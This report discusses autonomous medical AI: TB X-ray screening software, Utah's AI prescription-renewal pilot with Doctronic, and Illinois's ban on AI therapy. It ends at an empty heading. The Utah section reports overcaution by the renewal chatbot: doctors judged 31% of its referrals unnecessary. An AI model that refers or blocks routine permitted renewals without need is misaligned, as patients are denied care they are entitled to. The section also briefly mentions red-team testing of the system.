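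## Tuberculosis screening where there is no radiologist

Tuberculosis (TB) is a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs, that antibiotics can cure. It killed more than 1.23 million people in 2024, according to Carnimeo's *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* (2026). A chest X-ray can reveal it before the patient feels ill, but many countries with a lot of TB have too few radiologists to read the X-rays. At Hamisi Sub-County Hospital in western Kenya, health workers use a portable X-ray machine with software that identifies possible cases within minutes, according to PATH's *Diagnosing TB earlier with AI-enabled X-rays*.

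Software that screens X-rays for tuberculosis is autonomous medical AI, like the software for diabetic eye exams, but its result is not a diagnosis. People with a suspicious X-ray should have a laboratory test before anyone treats them.

### How a score becomes a referral

Developers train a neural network by adjusting it to bring its predictions closer to the known answers for a set of chest X-rays. The network then scores each new X-ray, from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1, for how strongly the image suggests TB. Malaysia's Ministry of Health's *Computer-Aided Detection or Artificial Intelligence for Chest X-ray* describes a second output, a copy of the image with the suspicious areas marked.

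The screening programme chooses a threshold score, and anyone above it gives a sample of sputum, the mucus coughed up from the lungs, for a molecular test such as Xpert, which detects the bacterium's DNA. People who score below the threshold get no TB test.

The same score can mean very different things in different products, and a score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of TB. Qin, Ahmed and colleagues ran five products on the same X-rays in *Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis (TB)* (2020). At a threshold of 0.8, JF CXR-1 caught 93.0% of TB cases and spared 48.7% of people a laboratory test, while InferRead DR caught only 35.4% of cases and spared 90.5% of people the test. A clinic that switched from JF CXR-1 to InferRead DR and kept the same threshold would miss most of its TB cases.

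The table applies their figures for a third product, qXR, to 1,000 people. As in the study, about 15% of them have TB.

| Threshold | Laboratory tests | Cases found | Cases missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (test everyone) | 1,000 | 153 | 0 |
| Low | 460 | 145 | 8 |
| Medium | 355 | 138 | 15 |
| High | 250 | 123 | 30 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium takes about 7 more tests for each extra case found. Going from medium to low takes about 15, and from low to testing everyone takes nearly 70. The best threshold therefore depends on how many tests a programme can afford and what else it could do with the money. The zero in the first row is slightly too favourable, because Qin and colleagues counted only TB that the laboratory test could find.

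*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes how a Médecins Sans Frontières screening project in Manila had to choose its referral threshold while it was running. The team first set the threshold at 25 out of 100 to match its on-site radiologists, who had been referring 35% of people. It raised the threshold to 28 after two weeks, when referrals reached 37.5%, and later to 32. Before the last change, the project referred 32.6% of people and found TB in 4.9% of everyone screened. Afterwards, it referred fewer than 25% and found TB in 4.2%. For every 1,000 people screened, that is at least 76 fewer tests and about 7 fewer cases found, although TB may also have been more common in one group than the other.

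### Five products and three radiologists in Dhaka

Qin and colleagues used X-rays from 23,954 people aged 15 and over who attended three TB screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, between 2014 and 2016. Everyone also had an Xpert test. One of three radiologists, with ten, six and one years of experience, read each X-ray. The five companies let the researchers use their software for free but had no role in the analysis.

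When the radiologists referred everyone they thought might possibly have TB, they caught 88.5% of cases and correctly cleared 62.5% of people without it. Set to catch the same share of cases, CAD4TB, one of the best products, cleared 75.8% of people without TB, which would have avoided many unnecessary tests. The weakest products, InferRead DR and JF CXR-1, cleared 64.5% and 64.1%, only slightly more than the radiologists. Only qXR and CAD4TB met the World Health Organization's target of catching at least 90% of cases and clearing at least 70% of people without TB.

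The radiologists knew only each patient's age and gender. A radiologist in a clinic might also know that the patient had TB years ago and recognise an old scar. That history matters because all five products were less accurate in people who had had TB before. They were also less accurate in people over 60. Nearly everyone in the study had symptoms, and all the X-rays came from one make of machine in a large city. Qin and colleagues suspect the software would compare even better in rural areas, where experienced readers are harder to find. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it.

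### The World Health Organization's recommendation

In March 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that software "may be used in place of human readers" to interpret digital chest X-rays for TB in people aged 15 and over. The recommendation covers screening, which looks for TB in people who have not sought care, and triage, which sorts people who come to a clinic with symptoms or other risks. It is conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

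WHO's expert panel reviewed three independent evaluations of three products without knowing the brand names. The evaluators set each product to catch about 90% of cases.

| Use | Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening | Software | 90–92% | 23–66% |
| Screening | Human | 82–93% | 14–63% |
| Triage | Software | 90–91% | 25–79% |
| Triage | Human | 89–96% | 36–63% |

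The panel concluded from the overlap that there was little difference between software and people. The overlap is weak evidence of that, because ranges this wide could overlap even if one of the two did better in every setting. The panel also pointed out that in many places the person reading the X-ray is a general practitioner with no specific training in radiology, who may be less skilled than the readers in these evaluations.

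The wide ranges are also why WHO wants each programme to calibrate the threshold on its own population. At a specificity of 23%, a programme would send 77 of every 100 healthy people for a laboratory test, which could overwhelm a small laboratory.

In a draft specification for manufacturers, WHO (2024) explained that software takes over only the radiologist's decision, while trained radiographers still take the X-ray, check its quality and look for implants or other objects that could make the software misread the image.

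WHO has kept the recommendation, which a newer guideline lists as "maintained" (WHO, 2025). It has also assessed more products since, and in June 2025 it announced that six products had met its standards after an independent assessment, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). *Beyond overall accuracy* (2026) notes that WHO has still not set a universal threshold, which makes sense given how differently the products score the same image.

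The recommendation still does not cover children under 15. According to WHO's *Consolidated Guidelines*, about 1.1 million of them fall ill with TB each year, around 11% of all cases, and national programmes record fewer than half of these children. Where there is no radiologist, the age limit leaves children with neither a person nor software to read their X-rays. The limit is reasonable while there is so little evidence of the software's accuracy in children, but researchers have a strong reason to gather that evidence.

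### Cases found and treated

The most useful recent field evidence comes from TB TRIAGE+, a trial in Lesotho and South Africa that followed people through to treatment. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers used CAD4TB software to screen 20,023 adults in their communities, according to IDSA Reporter's *Adding CRP to CAD-guided TB screening offers no benefit* (2026). Of the 78 people they identified as having TB at enrolment, 70 (90%) were receiving treatment by day 56. Software screening cost about $20 per person and $5,454 per case found.

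The trial also tested whether adding a cheap blood test for inflammation when the software's score was in the middle range could reduce the number of laboratory tests. Of the 73 people found by at least one method, the software alone found 69 and the software with the blood test found 60. The combined method cost 37% more per case. The trial shows that a programme without a radiologist can get people treated. It did not compare the software with radiologists or with no screening, so it does not show how many of those people would otherwise have gone untreated.

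A much larger programme in Delhi's slums X-rayed 168,568 people between July 2025 and March 2026. The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026) reports that the software flagged 18,377 of them, 16,866 completed the laboratory test and 877 had TB. The other 1,511 people flagged did not complete the test. If TB was as common among them as among those tested, the programme lost about 79 cases between the software's flag and the laboratory result.

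*AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* (2025) compared software with radiologists' original reports on X-rays from 39 county and township health facilities in Yichang, China. Among 273 people with confirmed TB, the software flagged 229 and the radiologists had flagged 70. The software may have caught more cases partly because it flags X-rays more readily. Even so, the radiologists missed about three quarters of the cases, which is a low standard for the software to beat.

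Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, found limited evidence on whether patients live longer, stay cured or have a better quality of life.

### Who must evaluate an X-ray in Europe

European law makes it much harder to let software read an X-ray alone. The EU's radiation safety directive, 2013/59/Euratom, makes a doctor, dentist or other qualified health professional clinically responsible for every medical X-ray, and this responsibility includes evaluating the result. So a hospital may need a person to evaluate each X-ray even where Article 14 of the AI Act would not require it.

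Britain has a similar rule. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require employers to ensure that each X-ray has a recorded clinical evaluation by a trained person they have authorised. This person need not be a radiologist. Many British hospitals use specially trained radiographers, which eases the shortage but still requires a person to evaluate each X-ray.

The dispute in Europe is mostly about normal X-rays. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark, which allows a product to be sold in the EU, for software that reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. A CE mark does not release a hospital from its duties under radiation law. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner and colleagues, 2023) tested the software on X-rays from 1,529 Danish patients. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays and cleared 120 of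 the 429 normal ones.

That is a low rate of missed abnormalities, and supporters can argue that radiologists should spend their time on images that need them. But the 120 cleared X-rays were only 8% of the total, so the software would have saved the radiologists little work. Clearing an X-ray as normal is also harder than checking it for TB, because it means ruling out lung cancer, heart failure and every other visible disease. If the software missed a European patient's cancer, a trained person would probably have read that image without it.

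### Software for the poor, doctors for the rich

An obvious objection to the WHO recommendation and the European rules is that together they give poor patients software while rich patients get doctors. If a European patient deserves a qualified person's judgement, a patient in Lesotho presumably does too.

How much a patient gains from automated X-ray reading depends largely on what screening she would otherwise get. In many places, that is a few questions about symptoms. WHO estimates from pooled data that asking about any TB symptom detects 71% of cases and correctly rules out TB in 64% of people without it. In the trial in Lesotho and South Africa, asking about the four main symptoms would have missed 46% of the people with confirmed TB, because they had none of them.

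Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people, 10 of whom have TB. By WHO's figures, asking about symptoms finds 7 cases and raises 356 false alarms. Software set to catch 90% of cases finds 9, with between 337 and 762 false alarms. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different populations, but it suggests that well-calibrated software can find more cases with about the same number of follow-up tests. Badly calibrated software could use up tests that other patients need.

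The laboratory test also answers part of the objection. If the software wrongly flags a patient, she gives a sputum sample before starting months of treatment, and the test usually shows that she doesn't have TB. But the test can't help someone whom the software wrongly clears, because she never takes it. In a clinic, WHO expects staff to keep investigating other causes of her symptoms, which gives them another chance to notice the mistake, but at a community screening camp she may simply go home reassured.

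In Dhaka, the best software would have given patients a more accurate TB reading than the radiologists did. But Carnimeo found that community participants in Manila had mixed views of the software's reliability and also wanted it to fit local healthcare needs.

The objection is much stronger where a radiologist is available and a programme stops using her to save money, because patients then lose her ability to notice other diseases. *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening* (Sebastian, Olaru and colleagues, 2024) raises the same concern. In the Dhaka data, radiologists marked 15% of X-rays as abnormal but not TB, and CAD4TB gave half of those a score below 11. The threshold for catching 90% of TB cases was about 50, so most of these patients would have received no warning from the software.

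A poor programme may also choose a high threshold because it can't pay for more tests. In the qXR example, that means missing 30 cases per 1,000 people instead of 8. This is unfair to those patients, but a radiologist with the same laboratory budget would have to ration tests too. Cheaper testing would help more than requiring a radiologist's sign-off. Newer molecular tests can run on battery power and give results in about 30 minutes, according to WHO's *Tuberculosis*, and WHO now recommends tongue swabs for people who can't produce sputum.

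Even where software is the best option today, a government could use it as an excuse never to train radiologists. Software can test a patient for TB, but if she keeps coughing after a clear result, the clinic still needs someone to examine her and tell her what else might be wrong. She effectively has no doctor if the nearest one is a day's travel away.

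## Utah's trial of prescription renewals by AI

Software that screens eyes or chest X-rays decides who needs another test. In Utah, a chatbot made by Doctronic decides whether patients should keep taking their medicines. A wrong decision can harm a patient directly, for instance if she keeps taking a blood thinner after a stomach ulcer starts to bleed. But she can also be harmed if she runs out of pills because her doctor has retired and nobody else can see her for two months.

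Utah and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025, and the service went live that December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. The plan is to phase out doctors' sign-off. Seven months into the partnership, doctors were still approving every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so the trial had tested the software's recommendations but not its use without a doctor's approval.

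### The rules Utah set aside

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The Office can relax state rules for one company at a time, for up to 12 months at first, if the agency that enforces those rules agrees. For prescriptions, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses the state's doctors.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which all parties signed despite the word "draft" in its title. The Division promises not to act against Doctronic for letting unlicensed software authorise renewals. The software also doesn't have to keep a medical record for each patient, as telehealth providers normally must. Privacy law still applies, and patients who are harmed can still sue.

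Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name so that someone is accountable for it, as the Office explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. But under the contract, the Division will not discipline a doctor for relying on the software if she only provides her name for the AI's renewals and never deals with the patient. The state has therefore given up much of its power to punish anyone for a careless renewal. This protection probably doesn't cover a doctor who reviews a case herself, so it will matter mainly if doctors stop approving renewals in advance.

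### From pill bottle to pharmacy

Suppose a man takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, and has no refills left. He opens a free Doctronic account, and the company must tell him that he is dealing with AI and how to complain to the state. He proves his identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of his pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches his. If it can't do this, he gets an email address for technical support.

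The software then looks him up in Surescripts, a network of records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor licensed in Utah takes over. Otherwise the chatbot asks why he takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests. It compares his answers with clinical guidelines, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or sends the case to a doctor. He can ask for a doctor at any point.

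When doctors no longer approve renewals in advance, the software will send each renewal straight to the patient's pharmacy. The pharmacist can see that it came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. The software can't change the patient's dose or start a new drug, and after a limited number of renewals the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

The contract lists 192 drugs, including vitamin E, antidepressants, birth control pills and the blood thinner apixaban. It leaves out opioids and other controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may misuse them. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company also left out injected drugs for safety. The state has since removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache pills.

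### Withdrawing the doctor in stages

Utah later made a similar agreement with Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants. Most of Utah's counties have a shortage of mental health providers, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate care. Legion's software cannot renew antipsychotics or controlled substances, including benzodiazepines. It must send a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

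The state added three more pilots in the autumn of 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Nolla Health's app issues first-time prescriptions for topical acne treatments. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans for women, but neither pilot had begun by 8 October. The table compares how doctors' involvement decreases in the three pilots whose stages have been published in detail.

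| Doctors' role | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve each prescription in advance | First 250 patients under the original contract; now 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests, with an agreement rate above 98% | First 100 patients |
| Review prescriptions after the AI issues them | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with an agreement rate above 99% | 500 patients, with daily reviews |
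| Check a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month | A sample each week |

The agreement rate is the share of the AI's decisions that the reviewing doctor would also have made. Legion must reach a fixed rate before its doctors can reduce their oversight. Doctronic's original contract requires the company to measure agreement but sets no minimum rate, so the Office has to judge whether the results are good enough.

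The change to medication groups makes Doctronic's test much more informative. Under the old rule, if 3% of the first 250 renewals were for blood thinners, doctors would have checked only seven or eight blood thinner renewals before the software began issuing them alone. If the new groups match the contract's nine drug classes, doctors will approve at least 2,250 renewals before the software is issuing renewals alone in all nine. But the new rule counts prescriptions instead of patients, so someone who renews three drugs in the same group counts three times.

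Doctronic's one-year term ended in October 2026, and the Office says it would have to decide whether to continue the pilot. In answers that cover the pilots added that autumn, the Office lists Doctronic among its renewal pilots and says moving to the next phase requires its approval. If the Office extended the pilot, Doctronic's doctors are probably still approving every renewal. The Office's description of the terms for Legion doesn't give Legion's current phase. Nolla's pilot started in September 2026 with a doctor approving each prescription, and it runs until October 2027.

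Doctronic must send the Office a monthly report with the number of renewals its software accepted and refused, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of. The Office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

The signed contract has no insurance clause, although it requires Doctronic to cover claims against the two state agencies. The Office now says companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or insure themselves, before enrolling patients. Doctronic tells patients in its *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* that the programme has malpractice insurance.

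Insurance helps a patient only if she can make a claim. In May 2026, about five months after the service went live, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the waiver and lifting the cap for renewals.

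### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the trial's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. Overall, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

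The AI sent the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, for example because the patient needed new tests. Doctors considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

| What happened | Requests |
| --- | --- |
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, and only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither doctor agreed yet | 22 |
| AI referred the case, and the doctor agreed it should | 193 |
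| AI referred the case, and the doctor thought this too cautious | 87 |

Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Without that number, nobody can calculate the margin of error around the 91%.

The 97% figure overstates how often doctors agree with the software. A second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had not agreed with it, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer test would also give the second doctor some of the renewals that the first had approved, without revealing the first doctor's decision. The 91% is the better estimate, and it is well below the 98% that Legion must reach. Doctronic's proposal to the state had cited a study in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but that was a different task, and Pavelle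 co-wrote the study.

Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing. They know the work better than an outsider would, but their employer benefits when they agree with its software. The Office has begun an independent review, and Utah announced outside evaluators along with its new pilots in October, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). The evaluators would help most by judging a random set of cases without seeing the AI's recommendation.

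About three months into the trial, the Office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who attacked the system had found weaknesses, but the Office judged that its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

### What 250 cases can rule out

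Legion can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests, because five would put the agreement rate at exactly 98%. Four in 250 is 1.6%, but with so small a sample the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 4%, so Legion could pass even if doctors would disagree with about one in 25 of its decisions in the long run. In the next stage, nine disagreements in 1,000 would still be compatible with a long-run disagreement rate of about 1.7%.

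A disagreement between the doctor and the AI can be harmless. The doctor may want a blood test that turns out normal, or prefer a 30-day renewal to a 90-day one. The two can also agree and both be wrong, because the doctor relies largely on what the chatbot has collected. If a patient forgets to mention a new kidney problem, both may approve a drug that he should stop taking.

Serious harm matters most, and it should be much rarer. If each renewal has a probability *p* of causing serious harm, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest rate of serious harm that is still plausible after *n* renewals without any.

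| Renewals without serious harm | Highest plausible rate of serious harm |
| --- | --- |
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 333 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

So 250 clean cases are too few to show a patient that the risk of serious harm is below 1 in 10,000. Showing that would take about 30,000 clean cases, and someone would have to follow up every patient, because a harmful renewal that nobody reports looks the same as a safe one.

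Even these figures overstate how much the first phase can show about the AI's safety. When a doctor approves every renewal, she may stop the dangerous ones before they reach the pharmacy, so a clean record shows only that the AI and the doctor are safe together. To learn how safe the AI is alone, the state has to count the renewals that doctors blocked and estimate how much harm each would have done. Doctronic's risk ratings are an attempt at this, and an outside doctor should repeat them.

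The monthly samples are even less likely to reveal a rare problem. Suppose the software issues 1,000 renewals in a month and one is dangerous. A doctor who checks a random 10% has a one in ten chance of seeing it, or one in twenty if the sample is 5%. The trial would then depend mostly on pharmacists and patients to notice serious mistakes.

Changing the software also weakens the evidence from earlier cases. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals after doctors found it overcautious. Some of the 87 patients in every 1,000 could then avoid an unnecessary referral, but the adjusted software might also approve renewals that the old version would have sent to a doctor. Michelle Mello of Stanford warned, according to TechTarget, that once people have accepted an AI system, its developer may change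 it significantly with less scrutiny than the original received.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the programme immediately. They argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that a patient who keeps renewing without reassessment may stay on a poor treatment for months or years. They also objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

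The state refused the next day. In its reply, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the state pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it had adopted many of the safeguards they suggested. It also complained that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

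The reply gives a good reason for not stopping the trial in April, but it doesn't answer the board's main objection, about what happens when doctors stop approving renewals in advance. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that, by July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, and that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor.

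Other groups supported the board. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and preserve doctors' oversight. The consumer group Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that renewal often requires individual judgement and is not low-risk paperwork. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, does not oppose AI prescribing but wants AI systems to earn something like a medical licence first.

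The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the Office and gives feedback on new proposals. This addresses much of the board's complaint about being left out, though the Office and the Division still make the decision.

### Should the AI see a patient's health records?

Doctronic's software can see which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed, but it doesn't routinely see the patient's full health record. That record might show failing kidneys, a pregnancy or a doctor's decision to stop the drug. In its May memorandum, the Office considered three options:

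- Require Doctronic to retrieve the patient's record or, if the patient prefers, give him a free video visit with a clinician.
- Recommend one or the other, but let the patient decline both and record why.
- Leave the rules as they were.

The Office chose the middle option. It argued that a strict requirement would hold Doctronic to a higher standard than many existing services. Doctors often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed, without asking a doctor.

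These comparisons weaken the board's claim that a clinician reassesses the patient at every renewal. But the Office acknowledged that an emergency doctor can examine the patient and that a local pharmacist may know him, while a chatbot can do neither. It also acknowledged that records matter most for long-term illness, which Doctronic's patients have.

Its claim that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most is less convincing. Metformin, a diabetes drug, is on the list, yet the memorandum gives kidney tests for people taking it as an example of what a record can add. The Office also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners have up-to-date laboratory results on file and see a doctor at about day 90, then twice a year. It would have little need for those conditions if the list already excluded such drugs.

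The strict option might also have excluded fewer people than the Office feared. The Office cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Many of them may have no record that Doctronic could retrieve, but they could have had the free video visit instead. If Doctronic had enough clinicians, only those who couldn't or wouldn't take a visit would have lost the service. Letting patients decline both the record retrieval and the visit is reasonable while a doctor approves every renewal. If that approval ends, the case for requiring one of them becomes much stronger.

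### Did the trial reach people who lacked care?

All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes cost as another barrier that the trial addresses. But a shortage in a county doesn't mean the people using Doctronic there are the ones who lack primary care.

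The Office doesn't yet know who they are. Three months into the trial, it had no robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about help in several languages, service at any hour and quick answers. It planned to study the effects on particular groups of patients later. In May it said that nobody could yet judge the service's safety and effectiveness with confidence, partly because it was unknown how people who choose the service differ from people who don't.

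Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", with many people renewing a second or third drug almost immediately. This suggests that they found the service useful, but it doesn't show whether they had no doctor or had one and preferred not to phone the office.

The trial's design leaves out some of the people who get the least medical care. Patients need an earlier prescription, so someone must already have diagnosed and treated them. This makes the service a better fit for people who have lost touch with a doctor than for people who never had one. Patients must also prove their identity online and upload a photograph.

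Many users could also see a doctor instead. Doctronic offers video visits with a doctor for $39 and had more than 100 doctors available in Utah when it applied. For a patient who can afford that, the AI saves money and perhaps some time. The gain is larger for someone who can't spare $39 or who would otherwise let the prescription lapse.

The company's figures for the harm caused by missed medication don't measure that gain. Pavelle cited 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States and attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription. That would be 37,500 deaths, but he included being unable to afford the medicine among those difficulties, and renewing a prescription doesn't make the medicine cheaper.

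The state could learn much more by asking users whether they have a regular doctor, when their pills would have run out, and what they would have done without Doctronic. The Office plans to record why patients decline to share their health records, which would provide some of this information because one suggested answer is that the patient has no previous provider.

Nolla's app can start treatment as well as renew it, so it could help someone who has never had a prescription. It costs from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). But it treats only adults whose acne isn't severe, so its use will provide little evidence about whether AI can safely start treatment for the chronic illnesses for which rural patients struggle to get care.

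## Illinois's ban on AI therapy without a licensed professional

While Utah is phasing out doctors' approval of prescription renewals, Illinois has banned companies from offering AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. IDFPR (2025), the state department that licenses therapists, reports that both chambers passed the law, HB 1806, unanimously. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 1 August 2025, and it took effect immediately.

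Like Minneapolis, Illinois was motivated by more than safety. The state wanted to protect patients, especially children, from unqualified AI products, but it also wanted to protect the jobs of mental health workers, according to IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025).

### What the law allows and forbids

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* defines therapy broadly, as a service to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. Nobody may provide, advertise or offer it to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional, such as a psychologist, social worker or counsellor, conducts it. The Act also limits what these professionals may do with AI.

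| Task | May a licensed professional use AI for it? |
| --- | --- |
| Scheduling, reminders and billing | Yes, if she takes full responsibility |
| Keeping records and therapy notes | Yes, but with the client's written consent if she records or transcribes the session |
| Finding other services for the client | Yes |
| Drafting treatment plans or recommendations | Only if she reviews and approves them |
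| Making therapeutic decisions independently | Never |
| Communicating therapeutically with clients | Never |
| Detecting emotions or mental states | Never |

Therapeutic communication includes offering reassurance or empathy to a distressed client, so a therapist can't give her clients a chatbot to talk to between sessions, even if she reads every conversation the next morning. She could perhaps approve each message before the client sees it, since the AI would then not be interacting with the client directly, but that would save her much less time.

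This makes the Illinois law stricter than an ordinary sign-off rule. The Act does not allow one professional to monitor many chatbot conversations and step in when something goes wrong. It also gives developers no way to earn permission with good trial results, which is how the maker of IDx-DR got permission from the FDA.

The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support from people who have had mental health problems, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. After a hearing, the department can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

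### Bans and disclosure rules in other states

*State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) compares the state laws in force in October 2026. Moen's company makes a mental health app, so it has an interest in these laws.

| State | Date | Main rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utah | In force May 2025 | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI; companies may not sell what users type |
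| Nevada | In force July 2025 | No AI presented as a therapist or "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care |
| Illinois | In force August 2025 | No AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it |
| Rhode Island | In force June 2026 | Nearly the same as Illinois |
| Vermont | Passed June 2026 | No AI therapy unless a licensed professional provides it |
| Tennessee | In force July 2026 | No advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional |

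Colorado and Maine also acted in 2026, according to The Professions Cloud's *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (2026). Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, counts both among seven states with bans, but six is probably the better count because one of the seven, Tennessee, has a law that covers only advertising.

California's legislature passed a bill that its author, Steve Padilla, said would have let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026). California and New York are among 11 states with laws on "companion" chatbots, which must tell users they are AI and refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Quartz (2026) reported that Texas and Pennsylvania have pursued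 chatbot companies under older consumer-protection and medical-licensing laws.

Illinois relies on complaints to enforce its ban. By early December 2026, there were no widely reported fines under the Act and no reported court challenges. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, asked in the Daily Herald whether a company could comply just by putting a disclaimer on its website. The institute also suggested in a commentary that the US Supreme Court case *Chiles v. Salazar* could help someone challenge the ban. That case concerned whether restrictions on what counsellors tell clients limit free speech or merely regulate professional conduct.

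### Too few therapists

The United States has about 1,600 people with depression or anxiety alone for every available mental health provider, according to Dartmouth researcher Nicholas Jacobson in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). A therapist who held 25 sessions a week for 46 weeks a year could treat about 96 patients a year, or 6% of the 1,600, if each needed 12 sessions. At an assumed $150 a session, a patient without insurance would pay $1,800 for 12 sessions.

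Waits for mental health services average more than three months, according to research cited in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026). These shortage and waiting figures are not specific to Illinois, where waits may differ a lot between Chicago and rural counties. Many people with mental health problems also want to handle them alone or feel too busy for treatment, so some would use a chatbot even if a therapist were available.

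Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI marketed as the "first AI designed for therapy", is the clearest case of a service withdrawing from Illinois. Within days of the signing, people in Illinois could not set up a profile, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the app later urged them to email their legislators. Another app, Earkick, changed its chatbot's description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care", according to Newsday.

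It is hard to tell how much Ash's users in Illinois lost. Slingshot has published a study of people using Ash, but The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study* points out that it had no comparison group and so can't show that Ash made them better. Its author consults for Slingshot, which makes the admission more credible.

### The Therabot trial

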